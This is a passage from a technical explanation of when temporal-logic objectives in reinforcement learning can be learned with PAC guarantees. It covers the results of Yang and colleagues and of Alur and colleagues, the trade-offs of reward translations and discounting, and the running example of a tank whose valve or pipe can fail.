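Discounted reward avoids the problem because the choice of position barely affects the score when p is small. If each full hour earns 1 point, γ is 0.99 and p is one in a million, staying in the good position scores 100 and staying in the bad one scores 99.99, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can return either policy. The same two policies score 1 and 0 under a yes-or-no objective such as objective 3.

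### Which formulas an agent can learn

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary. To show that no other formula is learnable, they look for an endless, repeating history that meets the formula but could still turn into a failure after any number of repetitions, or one that fails but could still turn into a success. For objectives 1, 2 and 3, "always full" is such a history, because the tank could become low forever at any time.

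To see that every formula that isn't finitary has a history of this kind, we can take a deterministic automaton for the formula and look at its loops. Repeating a loop forever either meets the formula or fails it:

- If no successful loop leads to a failing one, success is certain as soon as the automaton enters a successful loop. The formula is then a guarantee formula, which means that a finite history can prove every success.
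- If no failing loop leads to a successful one, failure is certain as soon as the automaton enters a failing loop. The formula is then a safety formula, so a finite history can prove every failure.

A formula with both properties is finitary. Any other formula has a loop that leads to a loop of the opposite kind. We can then build two environments that, like the two tanks, repeat the first loop until the rare event. After the event, one action continues the first loop forever and the other switches to the loop of the opposite kind.

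None of the 55 specification patterns in the Spot collection from the previous section is finitary, so no learning algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for any of them in every environment. Objectives 4 and 5 have no LTL formula, but no algorithm can give this guarantee for them either, because of the two tanks, the one that stays full forever meets both and the one that is low forever after a burst fails both.

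Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm works for all safety objectives. The algorithms they consider update their policy forever, and a PAC guarantee limits how many of these policies fall short. The impossibility therefore holds even when the agent never has to stop learning and commit to a policy. Their proof gives one safety objective that is impossible to learn, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to each formula separately.

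### Fifteen algorithms

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms are sensitive to p in practice. They combined five ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning methods, which gave 15 algorithms.

Their main test used one of the two environments from the proof and the formula "eventually reach the good outcome". They tried five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001, and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training until their estimate of how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best had a standard deviation of at most one percentage point. A second test used a small grid in which the agent had to reach a goal. Some squares held it in place with a certain probability, and others trapped it forever.

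In Yang and colleagues' main test, the algorithm they report in detail almost never found a good policy from very few samples and almost always found one when given enough. As p fell, it needed more samples to reach a 90% success rate. The other algorithms and the grid gave similar results. Yang and colleagues describe the growth in samples as exponential, but this may only reflect how they chose the values of p. They lowered p by a constant factor each time, so a number proportional to 1/p would also grow by a constant factor.

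The experiment shows that these algorithms are sensitive to p even at ordinary values, not only when p is one in a million. It doesn't show how often real tasks depend on a rare event, because the researchers built the main environment around one.

### Learning a continuous objective

In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues prove a positive result: every continuous objective is PAC-learnable. Their definition of learnability is weaker here, because it no longer requires N to be polynomial. The algorithm reduces the endless problem to a finite one:

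1. It finds an H such that histories that agree for H steps have scores within ε/3 of each other.
2. It pays the agent once, at step H. The payment is the score that the history would have if one fixed observation and action followed forever.
3. It treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state, so the payment depends only on the present state.
4. It uses an existing PAC algorithm for finite horizons to find a policy within ε/3 of the best for this finite problem.

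The resulting policy is within ε of the best for the original objective. Replacing the objective can change the learned policy's value by up to ε/3 and the best policy's value by up to ε/3, and the learning algorithm adds an error of up to ε/3. (The paper uses ε/2 in place of ε/3, which overlooks one of these errors, but the theorem still holds.)

If a program can calculate the score to any precision, it can also find H. The whole learning method can then be written as a program that always finishes. This applies to discounted reward machines, for example, because a program can add up the first H rewards and bound the rest.

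The proof doesn't give a practical method. With H = 917, as in the discounted example above, the tank has $4^{917}$ possible histories of observations and actions, a number with 553 digits, whereas ordinary algorithms for discounted reward need only the present state.

Continuity is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Suppose an objective fails only if the readings are exactly F L F F L F F F L and so on, with one more full hour before each low one. It isn't continuous, because a history can follow this pattern for any number of hours and then break it. But in a finite environment, an agent with finite memory has no chance of following the pattern forever. Every policy it can follow therefore meets the objective with probability 1, so there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that is learnable for this kind of reason.

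### Can rewards replace a formula?

Agents can learn from discounted rewards, so a designer might hope to translate her formula into such rewards. Alur and colleagues ask when she can do this without knowing the transition probabilities. They require that every policy that is best for the rewards also be best for the formula, whatever the probabilities are.

For discounted rewards, no such translation exists even for "eventually full", and letting the reward depend on the entire history doesn't help. Suppose an operator can try a quick repair or a slow one on a broken tank. If the quick repair always works and the slow one never does, the quick repair must have a higher discounted score by some margin. Now suppose the quick repair has a tiny chance of ruining the tank forever, while the slow one has a tiny chance of succeeding each hour. The slow repair is now the better choice because it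 is certain to work eventually. But if both chances are small enough, the discounted scores hardly change, and the quick repair still scores higher.

Long-run average reward works better for simple formulas. For "eventually full", a two-state reward machine can give nothing until the first hour when the tank is full and 1 point per hour from then on. The average is 1 if the tank is ever full and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected average equals its chance of success. For objective 1, the three-state monitor can give 1 point per hour until the objective fails and nothing afterwards.

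No single reward machine that reads only "full" and "low" can make average reward work for objective 2 in every environment. Such a machine must give a higher average to an always-full tank than to an always-low one. But a tank can be certain to be full again and again, with gaps so long that its average is at most barely above that of an always-low tank. A second tank that is very likely, but not certain, to be always full then gets a higher average, even though the first has a better chance of meeting objective 2. Alur and colleagues left open whether tailoring the machine to the environment's states and actions could avoid this.

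Small errors in the agent's model can also matter more with formulas than with discounted rewards. Suppose the tank must always be full, and the operator has an old pump that has never failed. She can keep it or replace it with a new one, which has a 50% chance of working forever and otherwise fails at once. If the old pump never fails, keeping it succeeds with certainty. If it fails on average once in a million hours, keeping it is certain to end in failure, so she should replace it. A tiny error in the estimated failure rate can therefore lower her probability of success by 50 percentage points. With discounted rewards and γ = 0.99, keeping the old pump scores 100 or 99.99 and replacing it scores 50, so she should keep it in either case.

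An objective is *robust* if the best policy for a slightly wrong model always performs close to the best possible in reality. Discounted reward is robust, but safety objectives aren't. Alur and colleagues also consider translations that may change the environment as well as the objective, for example by adding an automaton's state. They prove that if each step in the new environment takes at most one step in the old one, no such translation can turn every safety task into a discounted one so that nearly best policies for the discounted task give nearly best policies for the safety task.

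### Ways around the theorem

A designer who needs a guarantee has to change the objective, assume something about the environment, or accept a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues classify earlier methods along these lines.

The smallest change is to assume that no possible transition has a probability below some known minimum. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues showed in 2014 that this is enough for a PAC guarantee. If the minimum is 0.001 and the agent has tried switch position A 4,603 times, any given event that A can cause has at least a 99% chance of having occurred. But the agent can't learn the minimum from its own record. An engineer might know it for a simple mechanism but could hardly know it for a fault that appears once in a century. If a possible transition's real probability is below the assumed minimum, the guarantee no longer holds.

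Another option is to give the objective a deadline, such as "never low two hours running in the next year". The formula is then finitary, so the agent can learn it, but nothing after the deadline counts. Long deadlines also make the guarantee expensive. If H is the number of steps, S the number of combined states of the environment and the automaton, and A the number of actions, the known upper bound on the samples is roughly

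$$\left(\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2 A H^4}{\varepsilon}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Extending the deadline from a day to a year multiplies the first term by about 49 million, even if S stays the same. The agent may need far fewer samples in practice, but the designer can't count on it.

In 2019, Pranav Ashok and colleagues proposed a method that drops the fixed tolerance instead. Their algorithm runs for a given time, then returns a policy and the best ε it can justify. That ε may be 1, which gives no guarantee about the policy. In the two tanks, the agent can't justify a useful ε until it has seen a valve lock or a pipe burst. This approach suits a designer who can wait and check the result before using the policy, but she can't know in advance when the result will be good enough.

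The remaining methods change how the formula scores a history. In the discounted logic by Littman and colleagues from the previous section, each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting objectives are continuous and therefore learnable. If the operators' chances of expiring are $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, the scores of two histories that agree for H steps differ by at most

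$$(1-\theta_1\theta_2\cdots)^H.$$

With one operator and a 1% chance of expiring each hour, the difference falls below 0.01 after 459 hours. With two such operators, as in "always eventually full", the bound takes about 46,000 hours, or more than five years, to fall below 0.01. The bound is based on the time until all the operators expire in the same hour, so the true difference may shrink sooner. As with any other discount, late failures lose most of their weight.

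She can reduce this loss by discounting only when the agent makes progress. For objective 2, progress means a full hour. Each full hour earns 1 − γ₁ and multiplies the weight of everything later by γ₁, while low hours earn nothing and leave the weight unchanged. A tank with exactly k full hours then scores

$$(1-\gamma_1)(1+\gamma_1+\dots+\gamma_1^{k-1})=1-\gamma_1^k,$$

and a tank with infinitely many full hours scores 1, however long the gaps between them are.

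This still doesn't always rank policies correctly. With γ₁ = 0.99, a tank that is full for 100 hours and then low forever scores 0.63. A policy that has a 60% chance of keeping the tank full forever, and otherwise leaves it low forever, scores only 0.60, although the first tank is certain to fail objective 2. Raising γ₁ to 0.999 corrects this case, but the same error returns if the first tank is full for 1,000 hours. In any environment, a γ₁ close enough to 1 works, but how close depends on the unknown probabilities. The score also isn't continuous, because a tank may still score 0 or 1 however many hours it has been low.

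In 2020, Alper Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a version that also discounts hours without progress, by a factor γ₂ closer to 1. This makes the score continuous, and Yang and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper that it is learnable. However, delays lower the score again. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, a tank that is full one hour in every thousand scores about 0.09, although it is certain to meet objective 2.

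Alur and colleagues show that an ordinary learning algorithm can handle the two discount factors. It discounts by 0.9999 throughout, and after each full hour it has about a 1% chance of ending the run, which has the same effect as discounting by 0.99. To compensate for the runs that end, it raises the reward for a full hour by about 1%.

Average-reward methods for omega-regular objectives have the same problem with their settings. In 2019, Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues proposed moving a run to a final state with probability 1 − λ after each visit to a marked state of the automaton. The run stays in the final state and receives a reward of 1 per step there, while all other states give no reward. The long-run average is therefore the probability of reaching the final state, which is 1 − λ^k after k marked visits. Discounting at progress events gives the same formula, so λ again has to be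 close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown probabilities. In practice, people use a large default value and hope it is large enough. Learning the best average reward also has no PAC guarantee without assumptions about the environment.

Finally, a designer can settle for policies that eventually approach the best value, with no limit on how long this takes. This is possible in the two tanks, because an agent that can keep resetting the tank and trying both positions is certain to see a valve lock or a pipe burst eventually, and it then knows which position is good. In 2021, Alur and colleagues knew of no algorithm that guaranteed even this for every LTL formula.
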